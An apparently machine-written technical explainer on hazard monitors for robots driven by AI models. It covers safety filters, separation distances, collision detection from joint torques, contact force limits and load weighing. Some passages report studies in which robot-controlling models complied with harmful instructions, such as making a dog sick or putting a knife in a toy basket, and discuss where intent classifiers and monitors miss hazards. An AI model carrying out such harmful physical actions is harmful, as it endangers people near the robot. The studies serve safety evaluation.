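# Safety monitors for robots that detect physical hazards without judging the user's intent

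## What is a hazard monitor, and what does it mean to ignore intent?

A hazard monitor is a part of a robot that checks whether the physical situation, or the next command the robot is about to carry out, is dangerous. It works separately from the model that drives the robot and does not judge why the user wants the act done. The idea predates these models. Factories have long limited the risk from robotic arms with cages or laser tripwires, as the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez notes in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026). A tripwire stops the arm regardless of who crosses it or why. Robots now run on general AI models that take instructions in ordinary language and work out the movements themselves, so engineers cannot map their paths beforehand.

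### Robots driven by general models

Embodied AI refers to AI systems that sense the physical world and act in it through a body, such as a robotic arm, a car or a humanoid. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from robotics in general in *From bits to atoms*. An arm that repeats a programmed movement is a robot but not embodied AI, because embodied AI connects learned perception and reasoning to action in a closed loop, where each movement changes what the sensors detect next. An error in perception therefore affects how the system moves, and physical dynamics can amplify the error before anything corrects it.

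Engineers traditionally build this loop as three stages in sequence. Perception turns camera images and depth readings into an estimate of what is where, planning turns a goal into steps, and control turns each step into motor commands. A foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) can take over any of these stages. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for planning, in which someone asks for a bottle of water from the kitchen and a language model combines skills from a library, such as moving to a place or grabbing an object.

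A vision-language-action model, or VLA, replaces the chain with a single network that takes in text, images and the robot's own readings and outputs a series of robot actions. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use the design. One popular method, described in the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, starts from an existing model of images and text. Such a model reads and writes in units called tokens, and developers reassign the least-used tokens in its vocabulary to represent movements. They then train the model on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control, paired with the matching instructions and camera images, until its output reproduces those movements. Google DeepMind says that its current VLA, Gemini Robotics 2, can control anything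 from a tabletop arm to a full-body humanoid, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*. But the Physical AI Safety Institute puts typical published success rates at only around 80 to 90 percent, even on controlled benchmarks.

### Why the monitor stands apart from the model

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) studied VLAs that cannot decline a request as a chat model can, because their only output is movement. Karne and Balaji gave π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, five simulated kitchen tasks and attached either a harmless or a harmful reason to each. One harmful version was to put the cream cheese in the bowl to make a dog sick. The model completed 97.1 percent of the runs with a harmless reason and between 95.4 and 96.6 percent of those with a harmful one.

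Models that refuse harmful requests in conversation may still comply when they control a robot. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drive a low-cost arm through three household tasks with an obvious danger, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. Astra refused none of the 15 trials, attempted the harm in every one and completed it in four. Grover then tried showing the model the camera frames and the instruction before the first motion and asking whether it would carry the instruction out. The answers would have stopped all 15 hazardous trials and none of 15 harmless ones. Evidently the model could recognise the danger, but the control loop did not prompt it to check. Grover's check is not strictly a hazard monitor, since it relies on the same model that drives the arm and shows it the instruction. Still, the result supports checking for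 danger in a separate step.

Separate checking is ordinary practice elsewhere in robotics. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that engineers of safety-critical robots rarely trust a learned controller unconditionally and use another mechanism to check its proposed actions. Kim and colleagues require every command to pass the guardrail before it reaches the motors. They also say the guardrail should share neither parameters nor training objectives with the model it monitors, so that the two do not fail together. They concede that this is hard when the guardrail itself contains a foundation model, because models from different makers can share training data.

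*WAtcher* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, offers a compromise. Its monitor is a small network that engineers can retrain, remove or replace without changing the model that drives the robot. But the monitor relies on that model to forecast what a command will do, so any error in the forecast carries over to the monitor.

### The definition

Write ŝ for the robot's estimate of the physical state (positions, speeds, forces, loads and whatever else the sensors support) and u for the command that the driving model proposes. A hazard monitor is then a function

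Δ(ŝ, u)

whose value determines whether u may proceed. The symbol comes from work on safety filters, components that pass a command unchanged when it is safe and otherwise alter or block it. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide such a filter into the monitor Δ, a fallback policy and a rule for intervening. Some monitors leave out u and evaluate the state alone. The value is often a margin, a number that shrinks as danger approaches, as in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026).

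Hazard monitors usually define danger using a safe set of states. In the definition Wang and colleagues use, a state belongs to the safe set only if it breaks no constraint and some available control can keep the robot inside the set from then on. A robot arm 20 centimetres from a wall breaks no constraint, but if it is moving towards the wall too fast to stop in that distance, it is already outside the safe set. A monitor that waited for contact would react too late to prevent the collision.

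The instruction is not among the arguments of Δ. If two users make different requests and the driving model answers both with the same command in the same estimated state, the monitor returns the same verdict. Words still matter indirectly, because the driving model turns them into u. The notation in Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by the founder of the company STATE16, brings the asymmetry out. The policy that proposes an action depends on the observations and on the goal, g. The function that authorises the action depends on the action, the estimated state, the active constraints and supporting evidence such as sensor health, and g is gone. (Or's complete guardrail also includes a semantic check of the instruction. A hazard monitor does without one.)

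The hat on ŝ marks it as an estimate of the world, which is all the monitor has access to. Ignoring the user's intent doesn't protect against errors in that estimate. For example, a warehouse robot receives the harmless instruction "move to the target pallet". It travels at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react, and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. It covers 0.30 metres before braking begins and 0.45 metres while braking, so with a 0.20-metre margin it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. If its view is obstructed and it can confirm only 0.8 metres, the monitor should not approve the motion. But if an outdated map shows an open aisle, the same calculation approves the motion, and the robot drives into whatever the map omits.

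### Three things called intent

An intent classifier instead reads the instruction, the surrounding conversation or the internal activations of the model controlling the robot, and estimates whether the user wants something harmful. Karne and Balaji tested the two main types, text guards and probes. Text guards are language models that label a request safe or unsafe, and probes are simple statistical classifiers that read the activations. The experiment kept the act, the objects and the scene fixed and changed only the stated reason, which a hazard monitor ignores. Given the same movements, a hazard monitor would by construction return the same verdict for the sick dog and the innocent snack.

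The word "intent" causes confusion because roboticists use it for at least three things: the user's reason for wanting the act done, what the robot should touch, carry or reach, and a bystander's likely next movement, as when a pedestrian "intends" to cross. The definition of a hazard monitor excludes only the first, the user's purpose.

A hazard monitor can use task information that does not include the user's purpose. For example, the rule "the gripper may touch the handle" specifies permitted contact and applies whatever the user's motives. The monitor can also predict what bystanders will do, because their behavior is part of the physical situation, and it would detect hazards less well without those predictions. In Bajcsy and Fisac's *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the monitor relies on a model of the person that contains a virtual adversary, which generates pessimistic predictions of what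 the person will do. The adversary makes the monitor cautious and does not imply a belief that the person means harm. Some designers leave out even more than the definition requires. *Safety with Agency* (2025), on assisted race driving, presents a filter that adjusts the driver's actions as little as possible and contains no explicit model of human intentions.

A monitor that ignores intent cannot tell some helpful acts from harmful ones. Chest compressions during resuscitation can break ribs, and the essay *open questions in physical ai safety* observes that an assault could involve the same force and the same fracture. A better camera would not help, because the two cases differ in intent rather than physical state.

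### How much the monitor can see

Kim and colleagues divide robot safety into action safety, decision safety and human-centred safety. Action safety means staying within physical limits by avoiding collisions, excessive force and pushing joints past their range. Decision safety means that the act is appropriate given what the things involved are. Their example of a failure is putting a soft toy on a hot stove, which a robot can do with perfect control. Human-centred safety means that people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time. Kim and colleagues argue for this division but do not test it, though it is useful for seeing what a given monitor can be expected to detect.

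Hazard monitors fall into three grades according to what they receive.

A **sensor-only monitor** is used for action safety. It can compute distances, speeds, forces and loads from sensor readings and proposed commands, but it cannot determine whether the arm is holding a sponge or a carving knife.

An **object-aware monitor** also recognises objects and some of their properties, such as hot, sharp or fragile. It can catch semantic hazards, which are dangers that depend on what things are, and so covers part of decision safety. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which roughly fits this grade. RoboGuard reasons about the robot's context to produce safety rules, then synthesises a plan that respects them. The line between this grade and the sensor-only grade is blurry. The monitor in *WAtcher* uses head and wrist camera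 images and learns from recorded physical events, so it may respond to how a dangerous object looks without identifying the object.

A **task-informed monitor** also receives a list of the contacts that the task permits. Robots are built largely to touch things, and without this list the monitor may be unable to distinguish an intended contact from an accidental one.

None of these grades does much to improve human-centred safety, because a robot can keep its distance and take care around every hot surface but still unnerve the people around it.

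### A kettle carried past a person

Barez points out that the movement of pouring a kettle is the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Carrying the kettle raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a robot arm must move a full, freshly boiled kettle from a counter to a trivet on a table. Its planned path passes half a metre from a man sitting at the table, and the trivet is 1.2 metres from him. Kim and colleagues suggest a clearance of 1.0 metre for a hot pan near a child, compared with 0.3 metres where collision is the only concern. Both figures are illustrative, and this example uses them for the kettle.

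The sensor-only monitor detects that the load is within the arm's limit and that the man is 0.5 metres away. Since that distance exceeds the 0.3-metre minimum, the monitor allows the command. If the man leans forward and the gap closes to 0.25 metres, the monitor intervenes, as it would if the arm were carrying a cushion.

The object-aware monitor recognises a kettle, infers that the contents are hot and applies the 1.0 metre clearance. Half a metre is now too close, so the robot has to take a wider route. Suppose it finds one and then lowers the kettle onto the trivet. The force sensor in its wrist registers a sudden push from below. A monitor that treats every unexpected force as a collision would classify this as one, and recognising the trivet is not enough to determine whether the kettle was supposed to land on it.

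The task-informed monitor has that missing fact in its list of permitted contacts. The list allows the gripper to hold the handle and the base of the kettle to touch the trivet, so the monitor allows the push up to a force limit. The list doesn't allow contact between the kettle and the man, and the 1.0 metre clearance still applies.

An intent classifier would allow "bring the kettle to the table" even if the robot's path ran five centimetres from the man's face, because nothing in the request suggests harm. It would probably flag the request if the user added that the water was for scalding him. The text guards that Karne and Balaji tested caught 92 to 98 percent of requests that stated the harm this bluntly, but at most 6 percent of those that only implied it. The added statement would not change the output of any of the three hazard monitors, so on the wide route they would still let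 the robot deliver the boiling water to the user.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

A monitor misses a hazard when it does not intervene despite danger, and raises a false alarm when it intervenes without any. The sensor-only monitor missed a hazard when it let boiling water pass half a metre from someone. Stopping the arm at the trivet would be a false alarm. Raising the clearance to 1.0 metre for every load would prevent the miss, but the arm would then also stop whenever it carried a sponge past someone.

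Intent classifiers face the same trade-off. Karne and Balaji recalibrated their text guards on harmless robot instructions, allowing false alarms on 1 to 3 percent of them. In 50 to 90 percent of the runs with implied harm, the robot still completed the task without a flag. To bring that share below half, most of the guards had to flag about 10 percent of harmless instructions. Grover rightly reports both error rates, since one means little without the other. His check caught 15 out of 15 hazards, but that is a small sample. Even if the trials were independent, a check that missed 18 percent of hazards would catch all 15 about one time in twenty, and these trials came from only three tasks.

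A false alarm from a chatbot's monitor annoys the user, but one that stops a robot can be dangerous. *Open questions in physical ai safety* gives the examples of an arm that freezes while holding something hot or sharp and a drone that halts in mid-air and falls. In the kettle's case, a needless stop leaves a litre or more of boiling water above the table, within reach of a man who may well get up to see what has gone wrong.

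## How does a monitor detect a collision before and after contact?

Two methods protect people from moving robot arms in factories. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before it reaches anyone. Power and force limiting lets a moving robot touch people but keeps the contact too weak to injure them. Both use only positions, speeds and forces, so they fit the sensor-only grade of hazard monitor. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) combined both methods on one arm in *Safe physical HRI*. They explain that separation monitoring acts before an impact, while force limiting depends partly on how the robot detects and responds to contact afterwards.

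### The protective separation distance

ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2016. It defines a protective separation distance, the smallest gap it permits between a person and any moving part of the robot that could hurt them. If the gap shrinks below that distance, the robot must stop. The distance is a sum of six terms:

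S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person travels before the robot comes to rest.
- S_r is how far the robot travels while the system is still reacting.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance.
- C is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

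The first three terms come from speeds and times. Write v_h for the person's speed towards the robot, v_r for the robot's speed towards the person, T_r for the reaction time and T_s for the stopping time. The person keeps moving throughout, so S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s). The robot holds its speed until the brakes act, so S_r = v_r T_r. If it then slows at a constant rate, its average speed while braking is half its initial speed, and S_s = v_r T_s / 2. Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, group the same terms by time:

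S_p = (v_r + v_h)T_r + (v_r/2 + v_h)T_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) takes from another ISO standard. The arm moves towards the person at 1.0 metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop. The three allowances add up to 0.2 metres.

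| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | C + Z_d + Z_r | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m |

The person's walk accounts for 59 percent of the total and the robot's movement for only 23 percent. Slowing the robot still shortens the required distance considerably, because the robot stops sooner and the person has less time to walk. At half the speed and the same deceleration, the arm stops in 0.15 seconds and the required distance falls to 0.69 metres. More than half of that reduction comes from the shorter walk.

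Each extra tenth of a second between an event and the first braking adds 0.26 metres, because both parties keep moving at full speed. This matters for monitors that use neural networks to find people in camera images. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that functional safety standards require the calculation to use worst-case execution times, so a network that is usually fast but occasionally slow has to be treated as slow. The paper's framework leaves out the braking distance because it aims to slow the robot early enough that it never has to stop. A monitor that serves as the last line of defence must include the braking distance, since it has to work when the earlier slowing has failed.

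The formula can give too short a distance if its inputs are inconsistent. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors that detect nearby objects, calculates an example distance of 0.236 metres for the UR10e, a commercial arm, before adding the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty in the person's position. It assumes a speed of 5 metres per second, a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 50 millimetres. An arm that brakes evenly from that speed in that time travels 250 millimetres, which raises the total to about 0.44 metres. The survey also assumes a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, which covers only two cycles of the robot's control loop and leaves no time for a sensor to detect anyone.

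### Slowing down instead of stopping

A monitor can also run the formula backwards. Instead of asking how much distance the current speed requires, it measures the distance and calculates the highest speed from which the robot could still stop in time. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses this form to limit a robot's speed along its path. Write S for the measured distance and a for the robot's deceleration, and let C now stand for all the allowances together. Substituting T_s = v/a into the separation formula and solving for v gives

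v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h

The example arm decelerates at 3.3 metres per second squared. Its speed limit is 1.0 metre per second at a distance of 1.09 metres, 0.65 at 0.8 metres and 0.23 at 0.5 metres, and it falls to zero at 0.36 metres.

Many factory systems approximate this curve. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells that use a horizontally mounted laser scanner with an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the protective field and runs at full speed when the warning field is clear. When someone is in the warning field only, the robot's speed rises linearly with the person's distance. If the inner boundary is at 0.36 metres and the outer one at 1.09, this rule permits 0.19 metres per second at half a metre, while the formula allows 0.23. The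 formula allows a higher speed everywhere between the two boundaries, so the simpler rule is more cautious.

The result depends heavily on what the monitor assumes about people. When the robot carries a kettle past a seated man half a metre away, its arm may move at no more than 0.23 metres per second if the monitor assumes he might get up and walk towards it at 1.6 metres per second. If the monitor assumes he will stay where he is, the required distance at full speed drops to 0.45 metres, so the arm may pass at 1.0 metre per second. The monitor therefore needs a limit on how fast he could get up and move.

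### Zones and body parts

Laser scanners and light curtains detect that something has entered a zone, but little else about it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* notes that the object may be a person, another robot or an automated vehicle delivering parts. A monitor that cannot distinguish between them has to slow the robot for all of them.

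Svarny and colleagues used a colour-and-depth camera and OpenPose, a program that finds people's joints and facial features in images, to measure the distance from parts of the robot to individual parts of the operator's body. Their arm, a KUKA LBR iiwa, moved at up to 1 metre per second, or 0.42 metres per second in its reduced mode. It repeated a task while an operator occasionally reached in to replace an object. The best-performing arrangement kept the arm at full speed until any body part came within a set distance, then slowed it to a speed that force limiting allowed. The arm stopped completely only when the operator's head came too close, a rule that a zone scanner cannot apply because it does not distinguish a head from an elbow.

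OpenPose sometimes detected people who were not there, so Svarny and colleagues discarded any detection with a confidence below 0.6. They chose that value by running the program on a scene with nobody in it. This test measures false alarms but not how often the cut-off discards a real arm or head, which matters more for safety. Commands to slow down or stop took effect at once, while a filter delayed any return to full speed until the operator had really left. The researchers also enlarged each detected point into a sphere to cover the flesh around it, so that the monitor would not overestimate the distance between the person and the robot. They acknowledge that neither the cameras nor the software had a safety rating.

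In a simulated stop from 1.1 radians per second, the arm began to slow about 9 milliseconds after the stop signal and then took 384 milliseconds to come to rest. These times exclude how long the camera and OpenPose need to find the person. Braking accounts for nearly all of the time after the signal, so faster computing in that period would shorten the stop very little.

Podgorelec and colleagues tried to save time by predicting a robot's motion. They monitored a large industrial arm using a prototype LiDAR, a sensor that builds a three-dimensional map from laser reflections. They also loaded a copy of the robot's program into the monitor, so it could calculate the arm's next position instead of extrapolating from its past ones. An arm that follows a VLA has no fixed program to copy. The nearest equivalent is the short series of actions that the model has just produced, so the monitor could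 predict motion only as far as that series lasts. The validation was also fairly coarse, because they inspected video recorded at 24 frames per second, and someone walking at 1.6 metres per second moves almost 7 centimetres between frames.

### What the 2025 standard changed

ISO/TS 15066 supplemented ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 listed four ways for people and robots to work together but gave no details for carrying them out. The 2025 edition includes most of the requirements from ISO/TS 15066. In Part 2, which covers complete robot applications, ISO (2025) put the separation distance in a normative (binding) annex and the contact limits for parts of the body in an informative annex, which offers guidance. Yet Hartmann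 and colleagues report that the main text now requires the company installing the robot to measure contact forces and pressures, which the 2011 edition did not.

Part 1, which covers the robot itself, has a binding annex on measuring stopping time and distance, the two quantities the separation formula depends on most. ISO (2025) also introduced two classes of robot in Part 1, along with a test of the maximum force a Class I arm can exert. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports more than 20 required safety functions, up from just a few in 2011, and predicts that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become its own standard.

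The new edition of the ISO standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because, according to ISO, only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, can qualify as collaborative. This is hard to apply to robots driven by general models, because the installer has to assess an application in advance and a general model may take on a new one with every instruction. The standard also doesn't cover homes. It excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can reach and any place open to adults who don't work there.

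The arithmetic applies anywhere, but Marvel and Norcross's *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* describes the monitor as an external observer system built into the robot's workcell. A kitchen has no workcell, so a robot that walks around a kitchen has to carry the observer system itself.

### Inferring a push from the joints

A robot arm can detect a collision after contact without any sensor on its surface. Each movement requires a predictable torque (turning force) at each joint, so a mismatch between the torque and the movement suggests that something outside is pushing on the arm. The direct method compares the applied torque with the torque that the arm's acceleration requires. But joint sensors measure angles, and calculating acceleration from angles means differentiating twice, which greatly amplifies small measurement errors.

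The generalised momentum observer avoids acceleration altogether. *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation and Effects of Uncertainty* (2025), which adapts it to flexible robots, draws on a formulation that De Luca and Mattone presented in 2003. The derivation starts from the equation of motion of an arm with joint angles q:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) + τ_f = τ_m + τ_ext

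A dot marks a rate of change, so q̇ is the joints' speed and q̈ their acceleration. M is the mass matrix, which describes how hard the arm is to accelerate in its current pose. Cq̇ collects the forces that arise because the joints move together (C is a matrix here, not the intrusion allowance). The remaining terms are the gravity torque g, the friction torque τ_f, the motor torque τ_m and the outside torque τ_ext, which is the only unknown.

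Define the generalised momentum as p = M(q)q̇. By the product rule, its rate of change is

ṗ = Mq̈ + Ṁq̇

The equation of motion supplies an expression for Mq̈ that contains no acceleration:

ṗ = τ_m + τ_ext − Cq̇ − g − τ_f + Ṁq̇

The derivation in *Collision Isolation and Identification Using Proprioceptive Sensing for Parallel Robots* (2023) then uses the identity Ṁ = C + Cᵀ, where Cᵀ is the transpose of C. The terms in C cancel, leaving

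ṗ = τ_m + Cᵀq̇ − g − τ_f + τ_ext

The robot can measure or calculate everything here except τ_ext. The observer therefore predicts the momentum as if nothing were touching the arm and compares the prediction with the actual momentum. The scaled difference is the residual r:

r(t) = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ_m + Cᵀq̇ − g − τ_f + r) ds ]

K is a gain that the engineer chooses, in units of one per second. Differentiating both sides and substituting the expression for ṗ gives

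ṙ = K(τ_ext − r)

This is the equation of a first-order filter. Whenever r differs from the outside torque, it moves towards it at a rate proportional to the difference. With no contact, r settles at zero. If a constant contact torque τ begins at time zero, then r(t) = τ(1 − e^(−Kt)). The monitor reports a collision when r passes a threshold h, which happens after

t = −ln(1 − h/τ) / K

With a gain of 50 per second, a contact torque of 20 newton-metres and a threshold of 5 newton-metres, the detection delay is ln(4/3)/50 seconds, or about 6 milliseconds. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels about 6 millimetres in that time.

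The monitor takes 36 milliseconds to detect a contact of 6 newton-metres, which is barely above the threshold, and never detects one of 5 newton-metres or less. Real contacts also build up gradually as clothing and flesh compress. If the torque rises steadily to 20 newton-metres over 20 milliseconds, the residual crosses the threshold after about 16 milliseconds, almost three times as long as in the ideal case.

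The pattern of torques across the joints helps locate the contact. A push on the forearm loads the joints between the forearm and the base but not those in the wrist. *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) uses this pattern to identify which link was struck. Because torque is force multiplied by leverage, a single torque threshold corresponds to very different forces at different points along the arm. A torque of five newton-metres at a joint could come from a push of about 6 newtons at a distance of 0.8 metres, or 50 newtons at 0.1 metres. A push directed through a joint's axis produces no torque at that joint, however strong it is.

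### Why the threshold cannot be very low

The clean filter equation holds only if the robot's model of itself is accurate. *SafePR* (2025) makes this condition explicit when it derives the same result for parallel robots, machines in which several linked arms hold one platform. If the model is wrong by a torque δ, the equation becomes

ṙ = K(τ_ext + δ − r)

and the residual settles at τ_ext + δ. The observer has no way to separate the two. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) treats the estimated outside force in just this way, as the sum of a collision force and a disturbance from all other sources, and sets out to remove the disturbance.

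Friction is a common source of δ. It changes with speed, temperature and wear, and a robot that infers torque from motor current has to estimate the friction in its gearboxes and subtract it. A torque sensor on the output side of a gearbox avoids most of that problem. Suppose the remaining error can reach 4 newton-metres in either direction. A threshold of 3 newton-metres would then cause false alarms. Raising it to 5 prevents them, but a push of nearly 9 newton-metres can go undetected if the error opposes it.

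An unfamiliar load can cause a larger error than friction. If an arm holds an object 0.8 metres from a joint, and the object is one kilogram heavier than the load in its model, the joint has an unexplained torque of nearly 8 newton-metres. That exceeds the 5 newton-metre threshold, so the monitor would report a collision as soon as the arm lifted the object. Factory engineers can enter the weight of each part in advance, but a household robot that picks up a kettle has to find out how full it is. Until it does, its monitor must either tolerate the error or raise false alarms.

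A higher gain makes the residual follow the contact faster, but it also lets through more noise from the joint sensors. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) describes the choice of gain as a trade-off between performance and robustness, with false detections of contact in extreme cases. It proposes adding inertial sensors to supplement the joint readings. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) also adds hardware, combining joint torque sensors with a force sensor on legged robots.

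Even a perfect observer can detect only that an outside force is acting on the robot, so the monitor also needs task information to distinguish setting a kettle on a trivet from hitting someone in the ribs.

### How hard may a robot touch someone?

Even when a monitor detects contact in 6 milliseconds, the arm in the separation example needs another 0.3 seconds and 150 millimetres to stop. If it struck someone at full speed, most of the harm would occur during braking. Power and force limiting therefore restricts the arm's speed before any contact, so that even an undetected first impact stays within limits. The arm can safely move faster if it is light, has soft padding and has no places to trap fingers.

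The limits differ by body region and by type of contact. In a transient contact, the robot hits a part of the body that is free to recoil, and the force is brief. In a quasi-static contact, or clamping, the robot presses the body against something solid and the force persists.

The speed limit for transient contact follows from a simple model. Treat the body region as a spring of stiffness k, and suppose that all the energy of the relative motion goes into compressing it. If m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body region, the mass that matters for the collision is μ, where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h. Setting the kinetic energy ½μv² equal to the energy stored in the spring at the largest permitted force, F_max²/(2k), gives

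v_max = F_max / √(μk)

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* calculates its force-based speed limit from the effective masses of the robot and the body part, the stiffness of the body part, and a force limit. Suppose the robot arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms and the force limit is 280 newtons. The arm may hit a free hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre at up to 1.4 metres per second. For a chest with an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, the limit is only 0.63 metres per second, because the chest recoils far less, even though it is softer.

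Clamping is much more dangerous because the hand cannot recoil. Suppose the same hand lies flat on a table and the limit for a sustained force is 140 newtons. The robot's full 10 kilograms now counts, and the permitted speed falls from 1.4 to 0.16 metres per second. Even that speed is too high, because the calculation covers only the energy of the moving arm, and the motors keep pushing until they receive a stop command. The robot then has to release the hand as well as stop. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) addresses this problem in machines whose own linkages can trap someone. It uses the momentum observer to estimate the line along which the outside force acts, which indicates where the contact is on the machine.

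The limits are based mainly on pain. For the pressure values in ISO/TS 15066, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which it began to hurt. The specification allows about twice that pressure in a transient contact for most body regions. Pain is a sensible criterion for someone who works beside a robot every day, and it leaves a margin before injury. But the researchers raised the pressure slowly, so the results are not direct evidence of what an impact does.

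Engineers who find the limits too strict want to replace them with limits based on impact data. Svarny and colleagues cite a "safety map" by Mansfeld and colleagues that uses less conservative limits drawn from biomechanical impact tests. Higher limits would let robots move faster and do more work, which would address the main commercial complaint about force limiting. A stronger objection is that the existing limits may be too high for robots used outside factories. The industrial standard is written for working adults, and tests on healthy adults do not establish what is safe for a toddler or a frail ninety-year-old in a home.

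Force limits also don't cover heat, and ISO excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids.

### Torque sensing, skin and proximity sensing

Joint torque sensing covers the whole arm with a few sensors, but it detects a collision only after contact and is least sensitive close to the joints. A sensitive skin, which covers the robot's surface with pressure sensors, also responds only after contact. However, it measures the push where it happens, so it locates the contact directly, and its readings aren't affected by leverage or by errors in the arm's dynamic model. The skin detects nothing on areas it does not cover, which often include the gripper and whatever the gripper is holding. If the robot is holding a kettle and the kettle hits someone first, only the joint sensors or a force sensor in the wrist can detect the collision.

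Proximity sensors on the robot's surface detect nearby objects before contact. Svarny and colleagues mention the Bosch APAS, an industrial robot with these sensors in its electronic skin. Because the sensors move with the arm, people or furniture are less likely to block their view than a wall-mounted camera's. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* describes them as well suited to speed and separation monitoring.

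How useful proximity sensors are for separation monitoring depends on their range. Suppose the arm from the separation example had sensors with a range of 0.2 metres and needed no allowances. The speed formula would limit it to 0.07 metres per second, because someone walking towards it would cover 0.16 of the 0.2 metres before it began to brake. Cutting the reaction time from 100 milliseconds to 4 milliseconds would raise the permitted speed to 0.36 metres per second. A short-range sensor is therefore useful for separation monitoring mainly on an arm that reacts very quickly. On arms that react more slowly, it can still soften a collision by starting the braking early.

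| Method | What it detects | When it responds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone scanner | An object inside a set area | Before contact, at a distance | Cannot tell a head from an elbow |
| Camera with body tracking | Positions of individual body parts | Before contact, at a distance | Hidden people and processing delay |
| Proximity sensors on the arm | Objects near the surface | Just before contact | Short range |
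| Sensitive skin | Pressure and its location | On contact | Bare areas, tools and loads |
| Joint torque sensing | Outside torque at each joint | Milliseconds after contact | Weak pushes, pushes near a joint, model error |

Because each method misses different collisions, engineers often use several together. Svarny and colleagues kept KUKA's own torque-based collision detection running alongside their camera system. If the camera lost sight of the operator's arm behind the robot, the torque-based system could still detect the contact. But the contact would be harmless only if the robot were already moving slowly enough, and the camera system would not slow the robot for an arm it could not detect.

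## How does a monitor detect an overload, a loss of balance or a forbidden zone?

Once a robot has weighed the kettle it is holding, its hazard monitor can check whether the arm can carry the load and whether the robot will stay upright while carrying it. A separate check for forbidden areas needs the robot's position, its speed and a description of each area. All three checks fit the sensor-only grade.

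### Weighing a load

An image can show an object's shape but leave its mass uncertain (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*), so the robot has to lift the object to weigh it. *PhysCaP* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this using only the torques in the arm's joints. The arm makes the same 15-centimetre lift with an empty gripper and then with the object, and *PhysCaP* subtracts the first set of torques from the second. This removes the effect of the arm's own weight and any error common to both lifts, leaving Δτ, the torque that the object adds at each joint.

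Let J_z list how far the hand rises for each radian that each joint turns. An object of mass m then adds a torque of mgJ_z, and the best fit across all the joints is

m̂ = J_z · Δτ / (g|J_z|²)

For example, if the object adds 5.9 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder, with a leverage of 0.6 metres, and 2.9 newton-metres at the elbow, with a leverage of 0.3 metres, the formula gives a mass of 1.0 kilogram.

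In 250 measurements of five objects weighing between 13 and 963 grams, the average error was 38 grams. At 0.8 metres from a joint, that error equals 0.3 newton-metres, far below the 5 newton-metre collision threshold in the earlier example. Vision-language models misjudged the same masses by 134 to 217 grams on average, and giving them the raw torque readings did not significantly help. These results favour a dedicated calculation over a general model's judgement. However, none of the objects weighed as much as a full kettle.

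*The Dynamic Model of the UR10 Robot and its ROS2 Integration* (2025) describes a test in which an arm with a 10-kilogram capacity carried a robotic hand weighing less than one kilogram. Leaving even this small load out of the arm's model made its torque predictions measurably worse.

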